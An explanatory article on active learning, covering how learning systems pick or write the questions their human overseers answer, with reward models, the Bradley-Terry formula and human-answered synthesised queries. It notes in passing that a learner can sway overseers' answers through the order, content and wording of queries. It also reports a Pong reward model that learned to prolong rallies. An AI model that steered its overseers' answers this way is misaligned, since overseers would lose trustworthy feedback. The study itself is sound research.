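# Risks of letting a learning system generate the questions its human overseer answers

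## How a learning system puts questions to a human

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, a system chooses some of the data it learns from, usually by picking examples and asking a person about them. Researchers adopted it because human answers are slow and expensive to collect. Settles reported in *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2009) that marking up recorded speech sound by sound can take 400 times as long as the recording, or nearly seven hours for one minute of talk. Active learning now also helps train robots and chatbots, where the person often says which of two behaviours is better instead of labelling an example. Many of these systems pick their questions from an existing stock, while some write new ones. In both cases the system partly determines the data it learns from, which creates the risks.

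The learner is the system in training. The overseer is the human whose answers serve as the training signal (older papers call this person the oracle or the annotator). A query is one question from the learner to the overseer. The learner starts with a few answers, or none, and sends a query, which the overseer answers. A training step then adjusts the learner so that its predictions fit the new answer along with the earlier ones. The adjusted learner selects the next query, so each query depends on the answers that came before it. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for systems built on large language models. The loop stops when the budget for answers runs out, or when the learner meets some other condition, such as changing little with further training.

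In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated hopping robot to do a backflip, but nobody had a formula for what counts as a good one. The robot began by moving at random. Software cut its movements into clips of a second or two and showed the overseer two clips at a time, and the overseer picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the robot's control program trained to produce movements that the network rated highly. Those movements supplied new clips for new queries to the overseer. After 900 queries, which took less than an hour of human time, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright.

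### Labels and comparisons

A query can ask the overseer to label a single item by saying what it is or how good it is. For example, pressing the spam button in an email program labels one message as junk. A query can also ask the overseer to compare two options and pick one. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, the company's site for trying out its models, describes an everyday case in which users occasionally see two responses to their prompt side by side and the site asks which they prefer.

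Comparisons carry less detail than scores because the overseer says only which option is better, not by how much. But Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. On their robot tasks, the learner also did much better when it learned from comparisons than from exact numerical scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

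An overseer may also have no preference, or be unable to judge. Christiano and colleagues gave their paid raters "tie" and "can't tell" buttons. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, while "can't tell" removed the pair from the data. The written instructions asked raters to use "can't tell" as little as possible.

### The reward model

A spam filter only has to predict the labels that people give it, but teaching behaviour takes an extra stage. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For a robot scrambling an egg, an engineer would have to write a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to produce a high number when the egg is coming along well and a low one otherwise. If the formula is slightly wrong, the robot will learn to score well on it while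 ruining the egg.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) trace the difficulty to people often having only an implicit understanding of what they want. People can recognise a good result without being able to define one. A reward model uses that ability by learning from the overseer's answers to predict how good a behaviour is, and its predictions replace the missing score. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating *what* to achieve, which the reward model learns from the human, from *how* to achieve it, which the system works out by trial and error.

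The plan depends on the assumption that judging an output is easier than producing it, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge. They note that when the output is only a yes or no, checking it can be as hard as working out the answer from scratch. They think the assumption holds again if the system must also explain its answer.

A reward model also reduces how much behaviour humans have to judge. The overseers in the 2017 experiments judged less than 1% of what the learner did, and the reward model scored the rest. But the reward model can be badly wrong about behaviour that no query has covered. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they gathered all the answers at the start of training and none later. In the table-tennis game Pong, the learner sometimes came to avoid losing points without trying to win them, which led to endless rallies. Queries therefore have to continue as the learner's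 behaviour changes.

Chatbots get much of their manner this way, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers usually build its reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing the last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and its response (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Automatic checkers can now supply the reward for mathematics and programming, but Liu and colleagues regard them as a complement to human comparisons because no checker can measure tone or helpfulness. Leading companies still use human comparisons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks for which it engages crowd workers.

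### From a choice to a number

The reward model outputs numbers, but the overseer only ever says "this one". An answer model connects the two. It is the learner's assumption about how likely each answer is, given what the overseer wants and what the query contains. The standard answer model for comparisons dates from 1952 and bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r(A) for the worth of option A and r(B) for the worth of option B. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that the overseer chooses A over B as

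P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability of A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. The overseer picks the better option nearly three times in four and the worse one otherwise, which allows for slips and doubts. With a gap of 3 the probability rises to 0.95, and with no gap it is exactly one half. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

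Adding 100 to both worths would not change the result, which depends only on the gap between them. As Liu and colleagues point out, a learner can therefore learn only differences in worth from comparisons. An overseer who thinks both options are terrible and picks the less terrible one gives the same answer as an overseer who likes both and picks the one they like more.

Training infers the worths from the recorded choices by adjusting the reward model until the formula makes those choices as probable as possible. If overseers preferred A in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best fit puts A's worth about 1 above B's. An answer changes the reward model more when the model gave it a lower probability. When the model already gives A a probability of 0.73, another vote for A widens the gap by a step proportional to 0.27, while a vote for B narrows it by a step proportional to 0.73.

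The formula assumes that only the worth of the two options affects the choice. It has no term for how the question is worded, which option comes first, or what the overseer happened to notice. Researchers often relax this assumption slightly. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in worth. Other versions, which Liu and colleagues review, multiply the gap by a number for how reliable a particular overseer is. These changes account for random error but not for a consistent bias, which the fitting procedure will count as worth. If two options are equally good, but the overseer picks whichever comes first six times in ten and the learner always shows A first, the fit will put A about 0.4 above B, and the mistake can't be detected from the data.

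The order in which two options appear can matter a good deal, at least when the judge is a language model. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports tests in which four language models each judged 1,200 pairs of summaries twice, with the order swapped the second time. When the models had to name a winner, the swap reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts. Human overseers may well be more consistent, but the Bradley-Terry model assumes that any reversals come from chance alone, and no real judge is likely to meet that standard.

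### Choosing, constructing and wording

A learner that can ask only a few hundred questions needs a way to choose them. An acquisition function is a formula that scores each candidate question by how useful its answer is likely to be. The learner asks the question with the highest score.

Choosing which questions to ask can substantially improve a system's accuracy. Settles describes a program that learned to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. It was right 81% of the time after 30 labels on posts it had picked as hard to classify, against 73% after 30 labels on random posts. Christiano and colleagues used a rougher rule. They trained three reward predictors, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and sent the overseer the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random, so a question that scores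 high on an acquisition function is not always a good one.

Besides choosing a query, a learner may produce the items that the overseer judges and write the words that accompany them. A system can have some of these powers without the others, and it matters which ones it has.

Some systems can only choose questions from a fixed pool, which researchers call pool-based selection. On each round, the algorithm in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) picks one comparison from its pool, obtains the answer and updates its estimate. The simulated human-robot system in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) can also construct questions, which learning theorists call query synthesis. Its model for predicting the outcome of each way of controlling the robot also generates the options to compare. The 2017 backflip experiment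 falls somewhere between the two, since the learner chose among clips of its own behaviour but had not made them to use in questions.

The wording of the instructions given to human raters can change what a system learns. In the 2017 experiments, the researchers wrote these instructions themselves. They wanted a four-legged robot called Ant to succeed at its task, and they told raters to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. On that task, the human answers trained the robot better than artificial answers computed from the task's true score, apparently because of this instruction.

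In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) let the learner add a note to its question. Their robot arm has to learn how to carry a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. From a ready-made bank, it chooses the pair of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. It can then add a note that names a feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the person, and asks the overseer to focus on that feature when comparing. In a study with 12 participants, the notes significantly improved the robot's estimate of the intended reward, and participants found the questions easier to answer. Merker and colleagues also changed the robot's model of how people answer, so that when the robot sends a note, the model treats the choice as depending only on the named feature. This change is sensible if people follow the note,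 but one participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

A language model that asks questions in free text has all of these powers at once, because it decides what to ask, makes up the content and chooses the words as it writes. Nobody else drafts the question before the overseer reads it. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to find out people's tastes in this way, which tends to start with broad questions and move on to detailed ones.

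A query can fail because the overseer cannot answer it well. In a post titled *Stupid Feature* on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user complained of being asked to choose between two responses that were practically the same, and at other times between two that were both wrong. A query that the overseer answers easily can also fail if the learner influenced the answer through its choice of question, what it showed the overseer, or how it phrased the request.

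## Writing new questions versus choosing from a pool

A learner can select its queries from a pool, select them from a stream, or construct them, which is called query synthesis. In stream-based selection, examples arrive one at a time and the learner decides whether to query each one before the next arrives. An email filter that selects from a pool or a stream can only query emails that somebody sent, while one that synthesises its queries can use any string of characters, including strings that nobody would write or understand.

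### Origins

Synthesis was among the first forms of active learning researchers studied. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, asked what a learner could work out by questioning a teacher who always answers correctly. With one kind of question, the membership query, the learner asks whether an item belongs to the category it is trying to learn. In Angluin's example, the category contains every pair of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. The learner might deal a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the teacher would answer no. Any ten different cards make a sensible question, however rarely the two hands come up in real games. Angluin expected synthesis to be harder in other subjects. A program learning from an expert to spot tumours, for example, might struggle to produce simulated X-rays with the features it needed to ask about.

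The alternative is to filter examples that already exist. *Information, prediction, and query by committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) analysed a way to filter a stream of examples. When an example arrives, the learner randomly picks two rules that fit all the answers it has received so far and uses each to label the example. It asks the teacher only if the two labels differ, because the answer is then likely to rule out a good share of the remaining rules. Christiano and colleagues used the same idea with their three reward predictors.

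Settles traces pool-based selection to *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994). Lewis and Gale wanted to train programs to sort news headlines by topic. They decided against having the learning algorithm write its own examples because they thought a human teacher would probably be unable to interpret them. Instead, their programs searched a pool of 319,463 Associated Press headlines. None of the ten topics covered more than 1 headline in 200, so a small random sample would have contained very few useful examples. Each program started with three headlines on its topic and then repeatedly selected the four it classified with the least certainty, until it had 999 labels. In most cases it did as well as a program trained on 100,000 or more random headlines. The labels came from keywords the news agency had already attached to its stories, so the experiment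 tested how many labels the method needs but not how well people answer its questions.

### Finding a cut-off

A guessing game that Freund and colleagues call high-low shows how much a learner can gain by choosing its questions. The overseer has a cut-off in mind between 0 and 1, such as the amount of sugar above which a drink is too sweet. The learner names a number, and the overseer says whether it is above the cut-off. The learner starts with 0.5, so either answer rules out half the range, and then keeps asking about the midpoint of what remains. After ten questions the remaining interval is 1/1024 of the original, so the learner has found the cut-off to within 1/1000.

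Now suppose the learner has to choose from a pool of 100 evenly spaced numbers. It can still halve the range by picking the number nearest the middle. After seven queries it knows which two neighbours the cut-off lies between, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities and there are only 101. The neighbours are 1/100 apart, and the learner can't narrow the range further because it can already predict the overseer's answer for every number left in the pool.

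A learner that can't choose its questions at all needs far more labels. If someone draws m numbers at random and the overseer labels them all, the nearest number on each side of the cut-off will be about 1/m away on average. That leaves an interval of about 2/m, so narrowing it to 1/1000 takes around 2,000 labels. Using random labels more cleverly would not help much. *On the Sample Complexity of Pac-learning using Random and Chosen Examples* (Eisenberg, 1992) proves a lower limit that works out at about 750 labels for a learner that must be within 1/1000 at least 95% of the time.

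Most of the reduction in queries in this game comes from choosing which questions to ask, rather than from writing new ones. A pool of 2,000 random numbers would locate the cut-off to within about 1/1000, and the learner could find the two neighbouring numbers on either side of it with 11 queries instead of 2,000. A small pool limits the learner's precision, but it doesn't make each label less useful.

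Selecting from a stream also saves labels, though the learner must look at many examples. In high-low, query by committee amounts to picking two cut-offs at random from the remaining interval and asking about a new number only if it falls between them. Freund and colleagues calculate that each answer then provides 0.84 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for an exact halving, so about 12 queries provide as much information as 10 exact halvings. But fewer numbers fall inside the interval as it shrinks, and once it is 1/1000 of its original length, only about 1 number in 3,000 leads to a question.

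This assumes that the overseer never makes a mistake. Halving discards part of the range after each answer, so one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true cut-off. An overseer who errs 10% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten answers right. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2017) gives a method that tolerates errors. Applied to the cut-off, it keeps a probability for every possible position and asks about the point that splits the total probability in half. With a 10% error rate, it then multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer indicates by 1.8 and those on the other side by 0.2. Later answers can correct an early mistake, and the number of queries still grows only with the logarithm of the precision. The proof requires errors to be independent and equally likely on every query, which is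 doubtful when a person is judging cases closer and closer to the cut-off.

### What constructed questions cannot tell the learner

Asking informative questions does not guarantee good predictions. Freund and colleagues demonstrate this with a learner that plays two games of high-low at once, each with its own cut-off, and is then tested equally on both. A learner that chooses questions only to get a full bit from each answer may spend them all on the first game. It would then learn nothing about the second cut-off and, if it guessed that cut-off at random, would keep getting about a sixth of the test cases wrong. A learner that alternated between the games would avoid this, so the problem is the acquisition function, which measures how much the learner finds out but not whether the test will require it. A learner that filters a stream has some protection, since the stream contains cases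 from both games in the proportions in which they occur.

Eisenberg and Rivest (1990), in a paper also called *On the Sample Complexity of PAC-Learning Using Random and Chosen Examples*, found a more general limit. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In PAC learning, cases come from a probability distribution that the learner doesn't know, and its error rate is the chance that it mislabels a new case from that distribution. Whatever the distribution, the learner must get its error rate below some small number ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of failure. Eisenberg and Rivest proved that, for categories such as a cut-off on a line or a rectangle in the plane, the learner needs on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) random examples even if it can also construct queries. That is within a constant factor of the number it would need without queries.

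This is compatible with the success of halving because the two results measure error differently. Halving finds the cut-off to within a certain distance, while PAC learning measures the share of cases the learner gets wrong. If the country's best-selling drink has a sugar content just above the cut-off, a learner that has located the cut-off to within 1/1000 could still mislabel that drink, and so be wrong about a large share of the drinks people buy.

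The proof generalises this idea. However many questions the learner asks, it will leave some gap around the cut-off where it has asked nothing. Suppose that a fraction ε of all cases sit at a single point inside the gap. The answers the learner has received fit a cut-off on either side of that point, so it can't tell which label is right unless a random example lands there. The chance that m random examples all miss the point is (1 − ε)^m. To reach an error rate of 1/1000 with 95% confidence, the learner therefore needs at least about 2,900 random examples.

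The limit no longer applies if the learner knows that cases can't bunch up in this way. Eisenberg calls a distribution smooth if, for some fixed number s, no stretch of length a contains more than s × a of the probability. If the learner knows s, halving reaches an error rate of ε in log₂(s/ε) queries. For an ε of 1/1000, that is about 10 queries if the cases are evenly spread (s = 1), or about 17 if they are up to 100 times denser in places (s = 100).

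A learner that only asks questions can be worse off than one that only receives random examples. Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, let the learner ask any yes-or-no question, including questions about the distribution, but gave it no random examples. When the distribution is unknown, such a learner can meet the PAC standard only if the number of possible rules is finite. It therefore cannot learn even a cut-off on a line to that standard, although random examples alone are enough to do so.

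These are worst-case results, and real data will often be smooth enough for constructed questions to save a lot of labels. But the results do show that a pool or stream drawn from real cases has an advantage, because the learner can see what sort of cases occur and how often before it asks anything. A learner that writes all its own questions has to get this information from somewhere else.

### The case for writing questions

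A learner that chooses its questions from a pool can't ask about cases the pool doesn't contain. *Textual Membership Queries* (Zarecki and Markovitch, 2018) describes two situations in which this matters. Data of any kind may be extremely rare, or there may be plenty of examples, but nearly all of them so far from the boundary between categories that the learner gains very little from their labels. For instance, a year of ordinary driving footage may contain hardly any near-collisions.

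Zarecki and Markovitch's program makes new sentences by editing a small set of labelled ones. It swaps a noun, verb or adjective for one of ten words with a related meaning, keeps only swaps that preserve the grammar, and repeats the process to find sentences that the classifier labels with low confidence. Adding these sentences and their labels to the training set improved the classifiers. Editing worked better than generating sentences from scratch with a small neural network, which was trained on only ten sentences and produced fragments such as "x this film." Today's language models could easily write fluent sentences, but the experiment doesn't show how well people would answer, because a trained model stood in for the human labeller.

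Ling and Du (2008) point out in *Active Learning with Direct Query Construction* that pools also take time to collect and search. Most pool-based methods have to score every item before choosing one. Putting every possible example in the pool would be impractical, because the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of features. A record with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible versions, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Ling and Du's program instead constructs a record directly. It sorts the labelled records with a decision tree, which is a branching series of tests on their features, and finds branches where the tree's predictions are least certain. It then fills in a record that would end up on one of those branches, choosing random values for any features that the branch doesn't test.

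This program made fewer errors than pool-based selection on 11 of 12 standard datasets, but the comparison probably overstated its advantage. The invented records had no true labels, so Ling and Du took the labels from a second decision tree, which they had built from the whole dataset, including the cases they later used for testing. The tree could also label any record, even one describing a patient who could not exist. People can't always do the same, as Lang and Baum found in 1992 when they asked people to label handwritten characters that a learner had constructed.

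An overseer's ability to recognise the question matters less when the answer comes from an experiment. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that works out what yeast genes do. Each query pairs a yeast strain missing one gene with a growth medium containing particular nutrients. If the strain grows only when given a certain nutrient, the missing gene probably helps make that nutrient. The software chooses an experiment by weighing its cost against what the result might reveal, and a laboratory robot carries it out. The software then discards the hypotheses that the result contradicts and chooses again.

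The test was fairly small. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists eight strains and nine nutrients, which the robot could add singly or in pairs, giving 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, but simulations suggested that five rounds over ten days would be enough for most of the genes. King and colleagues found that their method cost a third as much as always running the cheapest remaining experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists also tried the task. The best needed about as many rounds as the robot, according to a passage from the paper in lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

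Settles counts the robot scientist as query synthesis, although its 360 experiments could also be treated as a pool. Either way, every combination has a definite result, because the yeast either grows or doesn't. Later systems have had far more combinations to explore. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, OpenAI's language model GPT-5 and an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks found cheaper mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. They made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best previous result.

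### A scale of freedom

Many systems that question humans fall somewhere between choosing from a fixed pool and writing questions without restriction. The table below orders them by how much the learner decides.

| Source of the query | What restricts the content | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | People collected the examples beforehand | Lewis and Gale's headlines |
| Pool of the learner's own behaviour | The learner must have produced the behaviour while doing its task | Clips of the backflipping robot; the responses that people compare in chatbot training |
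| Synthesis constrained by real data | The content must resemble real examples | Zarecki and Markovitch's edited sentences; ReQueST, which invents trajectories using a model trained on real ones |
| Free synthesis | The content must have the right format | Angluin's poker hands; Ling and Du's records |
| Free synthesis with free wording | Only the limits that designers put on the learner | A language model that writes its own questions |

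With a fixed pool, the learner influences only which questions the overseer sees and in what order. When the pool consists of clips of the learner's own behaviour, the learner's actions also determine what it can ask about. A robot that never attempts a backflip can't ask the overseer about one, however useful the answer would be. But every clip shows something the robot really did, at least in simulation.

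Constrained synthesis lacks that guarantee and relies on a substitute, such as a list of permitted edits or a model of what real examples look like, so its content is only as realistic as the substitute allows. Zarecki and Markovitch's swaps keep the grammar of the original sentence but can still produce nonsense. In free synthesis, a query can be well formed and still mean nothing to the person answering it. Poker is an exception because its rules cover every possible pair of hands.

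A learner may control the wording of its questions without controlling their content, or the reverse. Merker and colleagues' robot arm could add notes to its questions but could not construct the trajectories in them. Angluin's learner could deal any cards but always asked whether the first hand beat the second.

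## Questions that humans cannot recognise

In the early 1990s, Eric Baum and Kevin Lang at the NEC Research Institute tested an algorithm that trained neural networks by constructing its own queries. It worked very well when a program answered the queries, but it failed on handwritten digits, where people answered them.

### Baum and Lang's algorithm

Their networks had a layer of hidden units between the input and the output. Each hidden unit corresponds to a flat surface that cuts the space of possible inputs in two, and the network's output depends on which side of each surface an input is on. Finding these surfaces from examples alone is NP-hard even with two hidden units, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

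Baum and Lang got round this in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* by using binary search. The learner takes one example that belongs to the category and one that doesn't. The right network must treat them differently, so at least one surface has to cross the straight line between them. The learner locates a crossing by asking about ten questions, each about a midpoint. It then moves this point slightly in various directions and searches again to find more points on the same surface. If each input consists of n numbers, n such points determine the surface, and the learner moves on to another pair of examples.

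When a program answered the questions, the method beat backpropagation, the standard training method, which adjusts all the weights little by little. On networks with 30 or 50 hidden units, backpropagation still got a tenth of its training examples wrong after 150 hours of computing, while the query method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. The query method also learned to tell, with 99.7% accuracy, whether a string of 200 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

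For that last task, Baum and Lang extended the definition to cover fractions, because a point partway between two strings has fractional entries and "an odd number of ones" means nothing for a string of halves. Their program could then apply the definition to any input the learner constructed. Baum had expected people to manage something similar. He wrote in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991) that queries "appear to be available in practice for most problems of interest", for instance by asking a human expert.

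### Blurred digits

Lang and Baum reported the results in a 1992 paper, *Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used*. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) write in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were very inconsistent. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) add in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* that many of the images contained no recognisable character at all. These images are worse for the overseer, because someone looking at a mixture of a 5 and a 7 at least knows which digits to choose between.

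Both problems follow from the way the algorithm searches. A computer stores a scanned digit as a list of brightness values, one for each pixel, and the midpoint between two images is the average of the two lists. A pixel that is black in the 5 and white in the 7 becomes grey. The result looks like two faint digits overlaid, which nobody would write. Real digits make up a tiny part of all possible images, and a straight line between two of them usually passes through images that are not real digits.

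The questions also get harder as the search goes on. If the overseer calls the first blend a 5, the next image is one quarter 5 and three quarters 7. After five answers, the stretch still in doubt is 1/32 of the line, so its two ends differ by only about 3% of the difference between the original digits. Because the learner looks for images whose labels it can't predict, its questions close in on the border between the categories, where people can't answer reliably either. Angluin and colleagues note that psychologists have found people to be generally inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

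The learner doesn't notice any of this if it assumes a reliable overseer. It counts each answer as worth a full bit, because it considers both answers equally likely. But if the overseer is wrong with probability e, the answer provides only

1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information if the overseer's error rate is 10%, 0.12 bits at 30%, and none at 50%, when the overseer is guessing. The questions that the learner scores highest can therefore teach it the least. Baum and Lang's method also needs many questions. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, so determining a single hidden unit's weights would take 784 points and, at ten queries each, nearly 8,000 answers.

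### Theories of an unreliable overseer

Theorists responded by dropping the assumption that every question gets a correct answer. Angluin and colleagues defined a "limited" membership query, which the overseer answers either correctly or with "I don't know", and a "malicious" one, which the overseer may answer wrongly. To cover the worst case, they let an adversary choose which items get an "I don't know" or a wrong answer. The answers are also persistent, meaning that a repeated question gets the same answer, so the learner gains nothing by asking again.

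Angluin and colleagues also offer a looser standard of success for when the overseer can say "I don't know". The learner's final rule is "nonstrictly" correct if it agrees with the true rule on every item except those the overseer answered with "I don't know". Under this standard, if nobody can say whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter how the learner classifies it.

They proved that a learner can still efficiently find rules such as "A and B, or C and D", as long as the rule contains no "not", even when some answers are wrong. The proof relies on a second type of question, in which the learner presents its whole rule and the overseer either confirms it or correctly supplies a counterexample. No human could check a neural network that way. The guarantee also allows the learner more time as more items get bad answers, which makes it weak for images. If 100 pixels in a blur could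 each take either of two shades, the blur would have more than 10³⁰ versions.

Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997), in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, assumed instead that bad answers occur only near the border between categories, and that real examples never come from there. Under those assumptions, they extended Baum's algorithm to learn a category bounded by two flat surfaces even when the overseer answers wrongly near the border. The second assumption is reasonable for handwritten 5s and 7s, since few people write anything halfway between them. It is much less safe in medicine, where borderline tumours occur and a diagnostic system will have to classify them.

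A third approach limits what the learner may ask. In *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012) imagine a program that learns to diagnose patients from their records. A record the program invented freely might look like gibberish to a doctor, but one that differs from a real patient's record in a few places would probably make sense. They treat each record as a list of n yes-or-no entries. A query is r-local if it differs in at most r entries from some real example the learner has drawn. With r = 0 the learner has only its random examples, and with r = n it can ask about any record.

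Changing even one entry in a record can be very informative. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain entries are "yes", and the learner doesn't know which entries count. Flipping an entry reverses the correct answer exactly when that entry counts. By trying this on many records, the learner can find the entries that count, even if some of the answers are wrong at random. Finding them from random examples alone, with the same kind of errors, is notoriously hard.

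For several richer kinds of rule, Awasthi and colleagues proved that changing on the order of log n of a record's n entries is enough, or roughly ten entries out of 1,000. Some of these proofs assume that changing one entry never makes a record more than α times rarer or more common. If α is 2, a record with ten changes is at most 1,024 times rarer than the original. Real records don't always satisfy this assumption. For example, changing "pregnant" from no to yes in a man's record takes one edit and produces a patient who doesn't exist.

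### Using a generative model to write the question

A generative model gives the learner another way to stay close to real examples. It learns from many examples to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a new example of the same kind. The learner can then search for the border between two classes among latent vectors instead of among pixels. Given the latent vector halfway between those for a 0 and an 8, a good model produces a 0 that narrows in the middle, whereas averaging the pixels of the two images would produce one digit faintly overlaid on the other.

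In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, Huijser and van Gemert (2017) used this to change the question. Their learner generated a row of images that gradually turned from one category into another, and the overseer marked where the change happened. People no longer had to say what an ambiguous image was, and each answer directly gave the learner a point on the border between the categories.

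Huijser and van Gemert tested whether people could mark where the category changed in a row of generated images. Ten people marked the same 30 rows, ten for each of three tasks: telling handwritten 0s from 8s, telling 0s from 8s in photographs of house numbers, and telling shoes from handbags. The annotators saw no change of category in 8 of the 30 rows, and 5 of those 8 showed shoes and handbags, which the model drew badly. Where they did see a change, their marks differed from the average by about 4 images for the handwritten digits, 1 for the house numbers and 9 for the shoes and handbags. In simulations, the method's advantage over ordinary labelling disappeared once the marks were off by 4 or 5 images.

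Huijser and van Gemert then trained classifiers on ten human answers. Average accuracy over the ten rounds was 88% with marked borders and 85% with ordinary labels for handwritten digits, 58% and 57% for house numbers, and 82% and 81% for shoes and handbags. Only the difference for handwritten digits was statistically significant. They did not time the annotators, and they say the method may not save time, because its purpose is to get more out of each answer.

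Schumann and Rehbein (2019), in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*, measured labelling time. Their learner classified film-review sentences as positive or negative, starting from only "good movie" and "bad movie". It picked latent vectors near its estimated boundary between the two classes, and a generative model turned them into sentences. They compared this with choosing from 1.2 million real sentences, in some cases by taking the one nearest to the chosen vector. Schumann labelled all the sentences without seeing which method each came from, and could skip any that were neutral or made no sense. Each method got 500 queries in each of three runs.

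| How the learner obtained the sentence | Skipped | Median time | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, from points scattered along the border | 28.1% | 1.4 s | 4 words |
| Generated, from points in steps along the border | 20.9% | 1.9 s | 5 words |
| Nearest real sentence, scattered points | 34.2% | 4.1 s | 9 words |
| Nearest real sentence, points in steps | 35.8% | 4.1 s | 10 words |
| Real sentence with the least certain label | 39.0% | 4.2 s | 10 words |
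| Random real sentence | 36.8% | 4.1 s | 9 words |

Schumann skipped fewer of the generated sentences than of the real ones, which suggests that the model had solved the problem of unreadable questions. The generated sentences produced the best classifiers for a given amount of labelling time, though much of the time saved came from their being half as long. When the number of labels was held equal instead, the nearest real sentences did best and one of the two generating methods did worst. More than half of the labelled sentences from the scattered method, and about half from the other, were already in the pool word for word.

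When Schumann and Rehbein converted the generated sentences back into latent vectors, the vectors also tended to land some distance from the points the learner had chosen. One sentence that Schumann skipped was "the plot is", followed by a placeholder for an unknown word. Schumann and Rehbein suggest that the learner had picked a point so close to the border that it carried no clear opinion, which left the model without a judgement to complete the sentence.

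### When language models write the examples

Much recent work uses large language models both to write the examples and to replace the person who answers. Among the systems Xia and colleagues review, APE writes new prompts and sends them to human annotators. Others have a language model write both the example and its label, then discard pairs that fall below an accuracy threshold.

*Backprompting* (2025) describes a way to build a filter that detects health advice without having a person label every text. A language model reads a real text, guesses what question it might answer, and answers that question to produce a new text. An early version of the filter sorts the new texts by predicted label, and software groups similar ones. A person labels only the text at the centre of each group, and the software copies that label to the rest. The central text is probably the easiest in its group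 to judge, so any borderline texts at the edges are labelled as if they were clear cases, without anyone reading them.

### Lifelike examples with no clear answer

Experts can now find it hard to tell generated images from real ones. *Automated carotid artery atherosclerotic inflammation segmentation in PET using MSR-Net* (2026) reports a test in which five experts each viewed 20 pairs of medical scans, one real and one synthetic, and tried to pick the real one. They were right 54 times out of 100, about what guessing would achieve, although the test was too small to rule out a true success rate of 63%.

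A generated image can look realistic without containing the information needed to answer a question about it. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) describes an attempt to generate ultrasound images of the carotid artery for patients of a specified body mass index. The images could look plausible without reliably reflecting the index, so an overseer who tried to estimate it from such an image would have no sound basis for an answer.

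A plausible image can also lead a human to the wrong answer. In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026), four radiologists compared synthetic MRI scans of tumours with real scans of the same patients. They found the quality of the synthetic scans acceptable on average, but in 30% of assessments they judged that relying on the synthetic scan would have led to a major change in the patient's care. The real scans revealed these mistakes, but no real scan exists for comparison when a learner invents the patient.

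One lasting difference between real and invented examples is that a real one can have a correct answer even when humans can't recognise it. If a radiologist can't read a real scan, a biopsy or the patient's later history may still settle the diagnosis, but an invented scan has no patient to check. Similarly, a person who writes a sloppy 5 meant to write a 5, but a generated digit that falls between a 5 and a 7 has no intended reading.

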